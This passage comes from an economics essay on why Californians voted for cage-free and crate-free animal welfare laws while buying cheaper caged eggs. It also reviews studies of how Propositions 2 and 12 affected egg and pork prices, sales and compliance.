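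Stores may also set prices according to local tastes, which affect how people vote. The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, something that changes the price but has no other connection with the gap between votes and purchases. Vukina and colleagues tried population, income and education. However, income and education very likely affect votes and purchases in ways other than through the price of eggs, and the instruments failed a standard statistical test. In one of the two versions of this analysis, the effect of price was no longer statistically significant. Vukina and colleagues are sceptical of these results and prefer the simpler analysis.

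Party registration had by far the largest effect. Where the share of voters registered with right-leaning parties was 19 points higher, the gap was about 11 points smaller. (The article reports 0.11 percentage points, but it measures the gap as a fraction, so 0.11 means 11 points.) This result is also nearly automatic, because right-leaning places tend to cast fewer yes votes, which makes the gap smaller unless cage-free sales are lower by just as much. Bovay and Sumner had found in *Animal Welfare, Ideology, and Political Labels* that places with more Democratic voters were more likely to support such measures.

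One result contradicts the model, although the article counts it as a success. The model predicts smaller gaps where people differ more. The education measure is high when most adults in a precinct have similar schooling, so a high value should go with a larger gap, but it went with a smaller one.

The most distinctive prediction of the free-riding explanation is that the gap grows with the number of people a ban covers. *Cost of Animal Welfare Regulation, Ballot Initiatives, and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, 2022) describes an earlier version of the study, which found larger gaps in precincts with more registered voters and presented this as evidence of free riding. The 2025 article rightly drops that test. Proposition 12 applied to the whole state, so a voter in a small precinct was deciding about as many hens as a voter in a large one.

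The earlier version also predicted smaller gaps where people were more averse to cages, and reported finding them, using voter turnout to measure aversion. In the published model, the gap widens as average aversion rises, if the spread of aversion stays the same. If researchers can reverse the predicted direction of an effect between versions and still find support for the theory, the data are a weak test of it.

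### Does concern grow with the number of hens?

The model assumes that a person minds every caged dozen in the state equally, however many there are. Californians eat about a billion dozen eggs a year, and by Vukina's count about 850 million dozen came from caged hens. In the worked example, the average person who cares has an aversion of about 90 cents a dozen. Taken literally, this means caged eggs make her worse off by about $770 million a year.

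Nobody would pay that, and few people could. Ana might believe that a ban does $40 million worth of good, as in the earlier example, but that is a judgement about how much the hens gain. She could believe it without being willing to give up $40 million of her own money, and *λ* is supposed to measure that willingness.

Woolley estimates what voters would actually give up. He divides the value of a ban into two parts:

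- what a person would pay for her own cage-free eggs, which he estimates from store sales;
- what she would pay for everyone else to switch, which he infers from the votes.

A typical buyer of caged eggs would pay 11 cents extra for a dozen cage-free eggs, but the premium in the data was $1.06. Proposition 12 would therefore leave her about 95 cents a dozen worse off, or roughly $23 a year. If she votes yes anyway, and votes only for the sake of the result, she must value the change in other people's eggs at more than $23 a year.

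Woolley compares precincts with different costs and estimates that the median voter would pay about $20 a year for Proposition 12, including about $17 for the change in everyone else's eggs. Shops can't sell Ana that change, so her purchases can't show how much she values it. Woolley borrows the phrase "collective trap" from Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) for a market like this, which most people would like to change but nobody can change alone.

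Woolley also finds that each extra dollar a year in cost lowered the yes vote among buyers of caged eggs by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. This contradicts the simplest form of free riding, in which everyone who cares votes yes whatever the premium. Voters seem to have weighed a limited concern for hens against what the ban would cost them.

This estimate depends on a questionable instrument. Woolley uses the cage-free share of the eggs that local supermarket chains stock in their other stores, which should affect local prices without reflecting local tastes. Without this instrument, he finds no effect of cost on votes. But he isolates the votes of caged-egg buyers by subtracting the cage-free share from the yes vote, and a chain that stocks more cage-free eggs will probably sell more of them. If 61% of a precinct votes yes and its cage-free share rises from 30% to 40%, his formula lowers the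 yes vote among caged-egg buyers from 44% to 35%, even though nobody has voted differently. This could explain part of the effect. He also finds that higher costs reduced support when he uses the number of food stores per household as the instrument, but that instrument predicts costs less well.

As a check, Woolley notes that his model predicts 64% of Californians would gain from the measure, close to the 63% who voted for it. This match is weak evidence for the model, because he fitted it to those votes. The $17 is also an upper limit, because his method counts any satisfaction people got from voting yes as concern for hens.

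Free riding doesn't require concern to grow without limit. Suppose Ana would pay $40 a year to get all of California's hens out of cages, and no more than that if there were twice as many hens. Switching to cage-free eggs herself would affect one hen in 40 million, which is worth almost nothing to her, so she buys caged eggs. She would vote for a ban that cost her $34 a year and against one that cost her $45. On this version, we can infer from a yes vote that the ban is worth at least as much to her as she expects to pay for it.

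It also changes what we should expect from experiments. If concern levels off quickly, a ban that covers fifty people may be worth little more to a voter than one that covers five. Even the original model predicts only a modest difference. The last factor in the formula is 0.8 if four out of five people buy caged eggs and 0.98 if forty out of fifty do, so the gap should be about a fifth larger in the bigger group. The cookie experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size, though neither version of the model explains why the experiment found a larger gap in the small groups.

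### What one shopper's restraint does to the market

So far we have assumed that Ana's switch takes exactly one hen's worth of caged eggs off the market. In practice it takes off somewhat less, because when she stops buying, the price falls very slightly and other people buy a little more.

The size of this leak depends on how buyers and farmers respond to price. On the US Department of Agriculture's estimate, a 1% fall in the price of eggs raises purchases by 0.14%. Suppose it also leads farmers to produce 1% less. If Ana gives up a dozen eggs, total production then falls by

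*1 / (1 + 0.14) = 0.88 dozen.*

In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), Norwood and Lusk put the figure for eggs at 0.91, which means other buyers offset less of the reduction than they do for meat or milk. Both figures are for someone who gives up eggs. They may overstate the effect of switching to cage-free eggs, because other shoppers can switch as well. A small fall in the price of caged eggs could lead some cage-free buyers to switch back, whereas few people eat many more eggs because eggs are a little cheaper.

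Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, call this effect dampening. A single shopper changes the price so little that economists normally ignore it, but the change reaches everyone in the market, and the small responses of millions of other buyers can add up to a noticeable fraction of her own purchase. A shopper who cares about results therefore has less reason to cut back. Kaufmann and colleagues show that people would buy too much of a harmful product even if each of them took full account of the harm.

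Survey evidence in the same paper suggests that most consumers care about results and that, on average, they believe in dampening, but Kaufmann and colleagues also find that many don't anticipate it. In a market with one product, these naive consumers behave more responsibly than fully rational ones because they overestimate the good they do. With several related products, they may behave less responsibly, and a mixture of naive and rational consumers may produce the worst results.

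For eggs, dampening probably adds only a little to the gap. John valued a better life for one hen at $15, and a leak of 9% reduces that to $13.65. He wouldn't have paid $21 in either case. Only someone who valued it at between $21 and about $23 would change her mind.

A sales ban keeps other shoppers in the state from buying the caged eggs that Ana passes up, but shoppers in other states can still buy them.

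Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) make a similar comparison for companies in *Exit versus Voice*. People who object to what a company does can boycott its products, sell its shares, or vote as shareholders to change it. Broccardo and colleagues show that in competitive markets, boycotting and selling shares are less effective than voting. Other customers and investors partly replace those who leave, and each person who considers leaving must weigh a personal loss against a small effect. A shareholder whose vote is decisive changes the whole company, so even a slight concern for others can be enough for her to vote for the cleaner policy. A ballot measure on cages works in much the same way, except that it binds every seller in the state.

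This argument assumes that shoppers ask what their own purchase will change. They could instead ask what would happen if everyone shopped as they do. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) analyses markets in which some buyers reason this way. If John did, he would compare $21 with the $30 that two better-housed hens are worth to him, and buy cage-free eggs without waiting for a law. If all shoppers in a state did, everyone who wanted the ban on these grounds would already be buying cage-free eggs, so there would be little or no gap. California's large gap suggests that few people shop this way, at least for eggs.

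In that paper, as in the model of Vukina and colleagues, harm to animals counts only to the extent that people mind it. The public good is the relief people feel when hens live better, and the benefit to the hens themselves is not counted.

### Surveys that look for free riders

Researchers can look for free riding more directly by offering some people a choice that affects only their own purchases and others a choice that binds everyone. Uehleke and Hüttel (2019), in *The free-rider deficit in the demand for farm animal welfare-labelled meat*, asked half of the respondents in a German survey whether they would buy pork with an animal welfare label, and the other half how they would vote on farm conditions for pigs. The free-rider deficit is the amount by which support in the vote exceeds support in the shop.

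Support was significantly higher in the vote. According to Faunalytics' summary, *'Free-Riders' And Animal Welfare Food Labels*, more people would vote for better conditions at a 60% higher price than would pay 10% more on their own. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody could adjust one answer to match the other.

The reasons behind the answers differed too. Moral attitudes mattered in both versions, but for people buying alone, expecting better taste mattered more. In an earlier version by Uehleke and Hüttel (2016), income affected the vote even among people with similar moral attitudes. This is some evidence that respondents considered how much more they would have to pay, which people who vote only to express themselves have little reason to do.

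Still, the deficit shows only that people answer the two questions differently, and free riding is one possible reason. Someone with separate preferences as a citizen and a consumer would also express more support in the vote. So would someone who wanted to sound generous and found it easier to approve a law than to promise to spend her own money, although the survey was hypothetical and neither answer required anyone to spend any.

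Other surveys have not found a deficit. *Consumers' willingness to pay for state animal welfare labeling* (2021), economist Henrike Schwickert's plan for a German experiment filed with the AEA RCT Registry, lists three earlier farm animal welfare studies that looked for one. Uehleke and Hüttel found a deficit for pork, but Carlsson and colleagues found none for battery cages in Sweden, and Tonsor and colleagues (2009) found none for gestation crates. Together, the surveys are weak evidence of free riding, though hypothetical purchases are a poor way to detect it because a free rider saves no money by admitting that she wouldn't pay.

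### People who will pay if others do

Some people who look like free riders may be willing to contribute, but only if others do too, which economists call conditional cooperation. Suppose Ana would gladly pay $34 a year for cage-free eggs if most of her neighbours did the same, but feels foolish paying while they all buy caged eggs. She buys caged eggs but votes for a ban, because a ban guarantees that everyone else will pay too.

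A free rider and a conditional cooperator make the same choices before the ban, but they react differently to news about other shoppers. In the model of Vukina and colleagues, other people's purchases don't affect a shopper's decision, so a free rider who learns that cage-free eggs have become popular still buys caged ones. A conditional cooperator would become more willing to switch. Schwickert cites a study by Mulder and Zomer (2017) in which people were willing to pay more for higher-welfare products when they had information about the products' market shares. This fits conditional cooperation, but popularity can also make a product seem better or more normal.

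Schwickert designed her own experiment to test the idea with a tax. The German government was considering a levy of 40 cents per kilogram of meat to help farmers pay for better conditions. She planned to ask 1,200 pork buyers to choose between schnitzels or sausages with and without a welfare label, once with the levy included in the price and once without it. If people are conditional cooperators, they should pay more for the label when they know that every other meat buyer is contributing. But the levy could also have the opposite effect, because shoppers who have paid it may feel they have done their part and choose the cheaper meat.

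Without a law, if most shoppers are free riders, cage-free sales stay low until the premium falls. If many are conditional cooperators, each purchase can encourage others once enough people have switched. The same population could end up buying mostly caged or mostly cage-free eggs, depending on what each person expects the others to do. A campaign that tells shoppers how few of them buy cage-free eggs might then reduce sales.

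### Voting to remove a temptation

Unlike free riders and conditional cooperators, who are content with what they buy given what everyone else is doing, a weak-willed shopper wishes she had chosen differently. Suppose Ana decides at home to buy cage-free eggs, but takes the cheaper carton in the shop and later regrets it. She might vote for a ban on eggs from caged hens to protect herself from her own choices, as someone on a diet might ask a spouse to keep biscuits out of the house.

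Economists often explain such behaviour by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens right now. Let *c* be the premium she pays in the shop, *b* the value to her, later on, of having bought the better eggs, and *β* (beta) a number below 1 by which she shrinks anything that isn't immediate. In the shop she buys cage-free eggs only if

*βb > c.*

When she plans next month's shopping, both the premium *c* and the benefit *b* lie in the future, so she discounts them equally and wants to buy cage-free eggs if *b > c*. Suppose the premium is $1.37, *b* is $1.60 and *β* is 0.7. She plans to buy cage-free eggs, but at the shelf only the benefit is still in the future, so she discounts it to $1.12, which is less than the premium, and buys caged eggs.

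Ana's reasoning doesn't depend on what other shoppers do. She would want caged eggs off the shelves even if she were the only person in California who ate eggs, and this is the clearest difference between weakness of will and free riding. The table below compares what a weak-willed shopper and a free rider would do, assuming that both buy caged eggs today and would vote for a ban.

| Situation | Free rider | Conditional cooperator | Weak-willed shopper |
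|---|---|---|---|
| She can sign up for a rule that binds only herself | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| She orders her eggs a week ahead | Caged | Caged, unless others switch | Cage-free |
| She learns that most people now buy cage-free eggs | Still buys caged | Switches | Still buys caged |
| A vote on a cruel product that she never buys | Votes for the ban | Probably votes for the ban | Has no temptation to remove |
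| A tax pays farmers to give up cages, but some caged eggs stay on sale | In favour if it helps enough hens | In favour if everyone pays | Gets little help with her own choices |

Weakness of will can explain why someone keeps buying caged eggs, but it can explain why she votes to ban them only if she knows her own weakness. If she is sure that she'll buy cage-free eggs next time, she sees no need for a ban to protect her from temptation.

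Caged eggs are also an unlikely temptation. Chocolate and cigarettes give immediate pleasure and do their harm later, but caged eggs taste much like cage-free ones, and their only immediate reward is saving a dollar or so. A shopper who wanted to bind herself could set up a regular online order for cage-free eggs, where available, without needing a ballot measure. Weakness of will is a more plausible explanation for buying meat, since giving up meat means giving up a pleasure.

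The German canteen experiment gives a hint that people choose more virtuously about meat in advance than on the spot. The film about pigs put people off choosing a meat voucher more than it put them off buying meat in the canteens. But they chose the vouchers with researchers nearby and just after the film, when it may simply have been fresher in their minds. Nobody in the experiment could rule out meat for their own future lunches, which would have directly tested whether they wanted to be bound.

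Ballot results are another source of evidence on weakness of will. Florida's ban on gestation crates and California's Proposition 2 regulated production, not sales, so shoppers could still be tempted by the same products in stores. Proposition 12 took caged eggs off the shelves, yet its share of yes votes was slightly lower than Proposition 2's. If many Californians had wanted help resisting cheaper caged eggs, support should have risen when a measure proposed to ban their sale.

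The same comparison is a problem for the free-riding explanation. A free rider who expected Proposition 2 by itself to help few hens had much less reason to support it than to support Proposition 12, yet the results were similar. Perhaps few voters knew the difference between a production standard and a sales ban. If they believed that both measures would free the hens and change what shops could sell, we can learn little about either explanation from the similar results.

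Repeating the cookie experiment with groups of one could better separate these motives. The ban would then bind only the voter, so a free rider who had just bought the cheaper cookie would have no reason to support it, while someone who regretted her choice would. If the experimenters also told some of the larger groups, before they shopped, what others had bought, the conditional cooperators would be the people who changed their order.

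## Prices, sales and compliance after California's Propositions 2 and 12

In these examples, a ban costs Ana $34 a year, assuming the price of her eggs rises by the full $1.37 premium for cage-free eggs. Economists have measured what Californians paid after the rules took effect. The lasting increase in egg prices looks smaller than that premium, though avian flu has made it hard to measure. Prices for the main cuts of pork rose by about a fifth and have stayed there, and Californians now buy less of them.

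### Egg sales during the 2008 campaign

Egg sales began to change before any rule took effect. Lusk (2011), in *The Effect of Proposition 2 on the Demand for Eggs in California*, compared supermarket sales in San Francisco and Oakland with sales in Dallas, which had no vote on cages. In the months before the California vote, demand rose by 180% for cage-free eggs and 20% for organic eggs in the two Californian cities, but hardly changed in Dallas.

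The 180% still represents few eggs. Animal Charity Evaluators notes that cage-free and organic eggs each gained only about one percentage point of total spending on eggs. Each extra article about the measure in the *San Francisco Chronicle* was associated with sales of about 4,700 fewer conventional eggs a week, in a market where people bought about 5 million. The study covers at most 28 such articles, so together they would have cut conventional sales by less than 3%.

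Cage-free eggs cost about $3.77 a dozen in these stores and conventional eggs about $2.53. At those prices, most people who voted yes evidently kept buying conventional eggs. Lusk's model also treats each article's effect as permanent, which is unlikely. Tonsor and Olynk (2010), also summarised by Animal Charity Evaluators, found that news coverage of animal welfare reduced demand for pork and poultry, but only until the end of the following quarter.

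### Egg prices after 2015

Proposition 2 and the import rule adopted after it both took effect on 1 January 2015, so studies of Proposition 2's effect on prices measure the combined effect of the two.

Comparing Californian prices before and after that date would be misleading, because egg prices were rising across the country. Economists instead look at how the gap between California and the rest of the country changed:

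*effect = (California price − US price, after) − (California price − US price, before).*

This method, called difference in differences, removes the effect of anything that moves both prices equally, such as the cost of feed. It assumes the gap between the prices would have stayed the same without the law.

In *Putting the Chicken Before the Egg Price*, Malone and Lusk (2016) compared daily wholesale egg prices in California with those in the country as a whole. In 2014 a dozen large white eggs cost 17.5 cents more in California. In the first seven months of 2015 they cost 70.4 cents more, so the gap widened by about 53 cents. Adjusting for fuel prices, wages and other influences raised the estimated increase to as much as $1.08, while using a forecast based on 2014 prices lowered it to 48 cents. Malone and Lusk estimated that Californian consumers lost $400 million to $850 million a year.

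That annual figure is extrapolated from seven unusual months. In the forecasting version, the law added $1.62 a dozen in January, 17 cents in March, less than 3 cents in May and 68 cents in July. Avian flu was also killing tens of millions of birds in the Midwest but no laying hens in California, which would tend to raise prices elsewhere and narrow the price gap. Malone and Lusk found no significant link between the number of infected birds and the gap, but the gap was smallest in May, when most cases occurred.

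Mullally and Lusk (2018), in *The Impact of Farm Animal Housing Restrictions on Egg Prices, Consumer Welfare*, used store records to compare egg prices in three Californian markets with those in three other markets. From December 2014 to September 2016, Californian shoppers paid about 22% more per dozen than they would have without the rules. The increase fell from about 33% at first to 9% in the last six months. For later years, they expected consumers to lose at least $25 million a year, or about $2 per household according to Lusk's *How Animal Welfare Laws Affect Egg Prices and Production*.

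The longer study is a better guide to the lasting cost, because it includes months when farmers had already adapted. But a national glut may explain part of the decline, since egg farmers restocked heavily after the 2015 outbreak.

By July 2016, California had about 35% fewer laying hens and produced about 35% fewer eggs than it would have without the rules. Eggs from other states had been making up for the fall in Californian production, but imports fell once the rules applied to them too. Extending the rules to imports probably prevented the near-total collapse in the state's egg production that Sumner and colleagues had predicted.

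### The cage-free rule of 2022

Since the start of 2020, the first stage of Proposition 12 had required 144 square inches for each hen, so the cage-free rule added only the cost of moving from roomier cages to cage-free housing. Oh and Vukina had earlier forecast that the price of formerly conventional eggs would rise by 65%.

Lusk (2022), in *Effects of Prop 12 in California*, compared wholesale egg prices just before and after the rule took effect on 1 January. The gap between Californian and national prices grew by 72 cents, from 70 cents a dozen to $1.42. He calculated that this made Californian eggs about 85% more expensive than they would otherwise have been. Xie (2023), in *Sales of Cage-Free Eggs*, a paper in an undergraduate research journal, estimates the increase at 25 to 73 cents and the loss to consumers at $223 million to $664 million a year.

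Lusk's estimate comes from the month before the new avian flu outbreak began, so the disease did not distort it. But a single month is weak evidence about lasting costs. In 2015 the first month's increase was more than three times the average for the first seven months, so the lower part of Xie's range may be closer to the long-run effect.

If stores pass on only 25 to 73 cents a dozen, someone who eats 25 dozen eggs a year pays $6 to $18 extra. Woolley found a premium of $1.06 a dozen in stores before the ban, or about $27 a year. The ban may therefore have cost shoppers less than the premium they had been refusing to pay.

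One possible reason is that stores charge high markups on cage-free eggs while they are a specialty. *The Real Reason Eggs Got So Expensive* (Windsor, 2026), an article for the campaign group The Humane League, cites figures from the animal advocate Lewis Bollard that cage-free eggs cost 19 cents more a dozen to produce, while the supermarket chain Kroger charges a dollar more for them in states that allow caged eggs. The 19 cents is a campaigner's figure and looks low beside the 40% higher production cost that Malone and Lusk cite. If it is roughly right, most of the premium that some shoppers refuse to pay is the store's markup rather than the cost of better housing.

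### Separating the law from avian flu

Between February 2022 and April 2026, American egg farms lost 151.2 million laying hens to avian flu, according to The Poultry Site's *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses* (2026). The average price of a dozen eggs in American stores rose from $1.60 in February 2021 to $5.90 in February 2025, then fell to $2.25 by April 2026.

As Windsor argues, California's rule cannot have been the main cause of the national spike, because prices fell while the rule was still in force and had also risen in states with no such law. The national increase of $4.30 was also about six times the top of Xie's range.

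In 2022, though, the costs of bird flu and the cage-free rule to Californians were closer. *Welfare Effects of the 2022 U.S. HPAI Outbreak* (Ferrier, Saavoss and Williamson, 2024) estimates that the flu cost American egg consumers $3.56 billion in the last three quarters of that year, or about $11 a person. Xie's estimate for the cage-free rule comes to about $6 to $17 a year for each Californian.

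The law and the disease also made each other's effects worse. When flu kills hens in one region, stores can usually bring in eggs from another, but California stores can bring in only cage-free eggs. UC Davis' *Bird Flu's Varied Impacts on Egg and Milk Markets* reports that wholesale prices passed $5 a dozen nationally and $7 in California at the end of 2024. California had lost about 10.6 million laying hens, and its egg production was 30% lower than in January 2022. The paper concludes that the cage-free rule raises prices in normal times and makes them swing more. By February 2025, a dozen eggs cost $9.32 in California, according to Axios' *Egg prices projected to rise 41% as USDA takes aim at California* (2025).

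Attributing the whole gap between California's egg price and the national price to the law during a shortage caused by disease overstates what the law costs in an ordinary year. The disease widened the gap because the law kept California from buying caged eggs.

Cage-free flocks do not seem to have suffered more from bird flu than caged flocks in early 2025. *How USDA's Egg Prices Data Exposes the Pitfalls of Corporatized Production* (2025), by the advocacy group Farm Action, cites government figures showing that flu had killed 12.3% of caged hens so far that year, compared with 7.8% of non-organic cage-free hens and 0.1% of organic hens. These figures cover only part of one year and depend heavily on where the outbreaks happened.

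### How many American hens are now cage-free

About 48% of American laying hens were cage-free in May 2026, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*. The share was 12.9% in 2017 and 24% in 2021, according to Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*.

The number of cage-free hens grew along with their share of the flock, which flu alone could have raised by killing more caged hens. Poultry Times reports 122.6 million cage-free hens in February 2025, or 42.1% of the flock, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2026) reports about 149 million by July 2026.

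California cannot take credit for all of this. Ten states have passed cage-free laws, and many supermarkets and restaurant chains have promised to stop buying caged eggs, though some have since retreated. The Department of Agriculture expected sales bans to cover nearly a quarter of the American population by 2026. If those people eat a quarter of the country's eggs, all of them cage-free, then about 31% of the eggs everyone else eats must be cage-free too:

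*(48 − 25) / 75 ≈ 0.31.*

This figure is rough because it ignores exports and differences between state laws, but it is close to Woolley's 30% for California in 2018. The 31% includes eggs that go to restaurants and food manufacturers, or to stores that no longer sell caged eggs, so it doesn't mean that 31% of shoppers choose to pay extra. Cage-free eggs also don't always cost more. In one week's supermarket advertisements, USDA found cage-free eggs at an average of $2.73 a dozen and caged eggs at $2.87.

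### Pork prices and sales since 2024

The evidence on pork is clearer, partly because economists can compare the prices of pork products covered by Proposition 12 with the prices of those it exempts. In *Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices* (2026), Lwin, Keller and colleagues, economists at North Dakota State University and the Department of Agriculture, used weekly store records up to January 2026.

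Pork in California became 72.7 cents a pound more expensive relative to prices elsewhere between the period before enforcement (January 2022 to June 2023) and the period from January 2024 to January 2026. The comparison leaves out the six months of partial enforcement in between, and it excludes Massachusetts because that state has a similar law.

That figure may be somewhat high. The paper's chart gives average gaps of 13.3 cents before enforcement and 75.3 cents after it, a difference of 62 cents. The averages may weight busy and quiet weeks differently, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Using the lower figure would reduce the estimated cost to Californians by about 15%.

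The table shows how California's prices compared with those elsewhere, and what share of all the pork sold in American stores Californians bought.

| Product | Price against elsewhere, before | After | Change in points | Share of US purchases, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loins | −2.0% | +29.8% | +31.8 | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Ribs | −5.1% | +16.8% | +21.9 | 11.8% | 8.8% |
| Shoulders | +0.5% | +16.8% | +16.3 | 9.7% | 7.6% |
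| Bacon | +7.9% | +24.1% | +16.2 | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| Ham | −31.8% | −18.0% | +13.8 | 18.3% | 16.0% |
| Covered pork overall | −0.6% | +14.2% | +14.8 | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Sausage (exempt) | +8.6% | +8.6% | 0.0 | 7.4% | 7.0% |

Sausage prices are the best evidence that the law caused the price increases. If the cause had been wages, rents or transport costs rising faster in California than elsewhere, sausage should have become relatively more expensive there too, but it didn't.

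The evidence on quantities is a little weaker. California's share of national purchases fell by about 16% for covered pork, but it also fell by about 5% for sausage, which the law doesn't cover, so the law may not have caused all of the decline in covered pork. There is also no sign that shoppers replaced expensive chops with sausage, which would have raised California's share of sausage purchases.

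Massachusetts is far from California but has a similar law, and its price gap with the rest of the country widened by 62.8 cents a pound. This increase is similar to California's, which makes a cause found only in California less likely.

#### Have the increases faded?

The first estimate came out in early 2024. *California Pork Prices Spike on Prop 12* (Neeley, 2024) reports that economists at the Department of Agriculture found that prices of pork covered by Proposition 12 had risen by 20% on average after 1 July 2023, and loin prices by 41%. Earlier forecasts were for a rise of about 7.7%.

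There was reason to think the 20% would not last. The economists had only seven months of data, including late July 2023, when the average Californian price was more than a dollar a pound above the national one. From mid-August to early December, the difference was about 20 cents.

The average increase has nevertheless persisted. In *California Retail Pork Prices and Consumption Two Years into the Proposition 12*, Lwin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) estimated the average increase for four major cuts at 20.2% in 2023, 20.5% in 2024 and 21.5% in the first half of 2025. The increase for loins settled at about 32%. In the 2026 data, prices for the five covered cuts relative to other states were still about 20 percentage points higher than before the law.

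The 20% figure is rounded and depends on which products are counted and how. The 2025 paper also gives 23.7% for the same four cuts, using another calculation, and 16.5% for all pork, including exempt products.

The increase in egg prices after 2015 shrank from 33% to 9% in less than two years. Pork, by contrast, may have stayed expensive because compliant pork is still a small, separate market. Nearly half of American hens are now cage-free, so many farms and distributors handle cage-free eggs routinely, but only about 5% of wholesale pork by weight is labeled as compliant with laws like Proposition 12.

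### Who receives the extra money

Lwin and colleagues estimate that shoppers in California and Massachusetts paid an extra $403.1 million for pork over the 25 months to January 2026. They multiplied the increase in each state's price gap by the amount of pork its stores sold:

- California: 485.5 million pounds at 72.7 cents, or about $352.8 million;
- Massachusetts: 80.2 million pounds at 62.8 cents, or about $50.3 million.

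This comes to about $193 million a year, or a little over $4 per Californian. It leaves out restaurant meals and the loss to people who bought less pork because the price rose.

To find out where the money went, the economists compared wholesale prices for compliant and conventional pork, which are the prices that packers (the companies that slaughter pigs and cut up the meat) charge stores and other buyers. Compliant pork cost 27.4 cents a pound more before enforcement and 51.6 cents more afterwards, an increase of 24.2 cents. Across the two states, the price gap in stores widened by 71.2 cents, nearly three times as much.

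| Stage | Extra money | Share | How the economists calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig farmers | $121.6 million | 30.2% | A premium of $10.18 a pig on 11.95 million pigs |
| Packers | $63.1 million | 15.7% | The extra wholesale cost of $184.7 million, minus the farmers' share |
| Retail stage | $218.4 million | 54.1% | The shoppers' $403.1 million, minus the extra wholesale cost |

The table does not show who profited. The packers' share is about 8 cents a pound, but packers have to keep compliant pork separate and track it. Sumner had forecast that this would add 19 to 21 cents a pound, according to Capital Press' *Has Prop 12 changed the price of a bacon-and-eggs breakfast?* Stores may also have higher costs when they buy from fewer suppliers. The farmers' share is also uncertain because the paper gives an average premium of $4.73 per hundred pounds but a range that starts at $4.85,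 so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

The retail share also depends on debatable choices about quantity. The wholesale figure covers 764.7 million pounds, including pork that went to restaurants and food manufacturers, while the store figure covers only 565.7 million. Lwin and colleagues acknowledge that using the smaller quantity for both raises the retail share to about 66%.

The other choice, counting only the 24.2-cent increase in the wholesale premium, matters more and works in the opposite direction. Lwin and colleagues assume that the earlier 27.4 cents had nothing to do with the law. That may be right if the pork was better in other ways. But if buyers were paying for the sows' housing, a store that switched from conventional to compliant pork had to pay the full 51.6 cents more. The retail gap would then have widened only about 1.4 times as much as the store's costs,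 and the retail stage would account for about 28% of the extra money instead of 54%. So the data don't establish that stores added most of the cost.

### Compliance, and farms in other states

Proposition 12 depends heavily on certificates because California stores can't tell from a cut of pork how the pig's mother was housed. Producers have to certify their farms and keep compliant meat separate all the way to the store.

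The exemptions for sausage and ground pork raise the cost of compliance per pound of covered pork. According to the economists Neeley cites, only about 60% of the meat from a pig is covered. Housing the sow to California's standard adds to the cost of the whole pig, but the rule gives buyers a reason to pay extra only for the covered meat.

Market data offer two indirect checks on compliance. Prices of covered cuts rose while the price of exempt sausage stayed level, which would have been unlikely if stores had widely ignored the law. There was also enough compliant pork, since packers sold 764.7 million pounds with the label and stores in the two states sold 565.7 million pounds of covered pork. But Lwin and colleagues count all covered pork sold in those stores as compliant. A supplier who sold conventional pork with a false certificate would not show up in these figures, and they can't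 be used to count violations.

A few farms outside the two states seem to have converted. Compliant pork rose from 3.4% of reported wholesale volume before enforcement to an average of 5.3% afterwards, with a peak of 7.2%. In 2024, the economists had expected that 8% to 9% of North American sows would have to meet the standard. Falling sales in California explain part of the difference. The wholesale records also leave out imports from certified Canadian farms, and packers sell some meat from compliant pigs without the label.

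This last practice makes compliant pigs hard to count. Lwin and colleagues estimated the number from spareribs, because packers label nearly all the ribs from compliant pigs. Each pig yields about 10.34 pounds of spareribs, so dividing the total weight of labelled ribs by that figure gives at least 11.95 million pigs in 25 months. Much of the ham from the same pigs goes to buyers who don't need the label, so some people in other states eat pork from sows kept outside crates without knowing it.

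Lusk's *California Animal Welfare Laws Impacts Egg Prices Nationwide* introduces a study by Carter, Schaefer and Scheitrum of how California's earlier egg rules affected other states. According to the summary in Faunalytics' *California's Standards For Confining Farm Animals Initiative*, American farmers kept fewer hens than they would have without the rules, and a larger share of those hens had more space. Farms in the Northeast, Midwest and South Central regions sent more eggs to California, while farms in the Southeast sent fewer. This is hard to reconcile with Mullally and Lusk's finding that total imports fell, unless the two studies compare different periods.

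### What lower sales show about preferences

Suppose Ana buys less pork loin now that it costs about a third more. This shows that some of the loin she used to buy isn't worth the new price to her, but not that she would bring back gestation crates. Before the ban, she could choose between two kinds of pork at two prices, and her choice gave some indication of how much she valued better treatment of pigs. Now she can choose only among compliant pork, exempt pork and other food.

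If a voter buys less pork when the price rises, that doesn't help explain why she voted for the ban. She would buy less whether she was a free rider who wanted the ban, voted for it only for the satisfaction of doing so, or had separate preferences as a citizen and a consumer.

If many people had been avoiding pork because of crates, some of them should have started buying it again after the ban, and sales should have fallen less than the price increase alone would predict. Animal Charity Evaluators cites a government estimate that a 1% increase in the price of pork cuts purchases by about 0.64%. On that estimate, the 16.5% increase in the 2025 study should have reduced purchases by about 10%, but they fell by 15.4%, so there is no sign of returning customers. However, other estimates of the drop in purchases per 1% price increase range from 0.07% to 1.23%, and stores may also have had less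 pork to sell.

Many shoppers may not have known that the hens had more room, in which case their egg purchases couldn't express a preference for it. Malone and Lusk used a monthly survey that asked how much people had recently heard or read about battery cages, on a scale from 1 (nothing) to 5 (a great deal). The average rose from 1.83 before January 2015 to 2.05 afterwards in California, and from 1.60 to 1.77 in the rest of the country. The two increases did not differ significantly.

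The estimates of consumers' losses also cover only what people lose as buyers of eggs and pork, not the value they place on better treatment of the animals or the benefit to the animals themselves. Woolley estimates that the median voter would pay about $20 a year for Proposition 12. At the prices above, the law costs an average Californian about $6 to $18 a year for eggs and $4 for pork, or roughly $10 to $22 in all. On this rough comparison, the law may have cost the median voter about what it was worth to her, but a family that eats a lot of eggs and pork could easily have paid more than that.

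## Whether support lasted once people were paying

Now that Ana pays for Proposition 12, she should want it repealed if she voted for it only because it felt good and her vote hardly mattered, but she should still want it if she knew roughly what it would cost and wanted it anyway.

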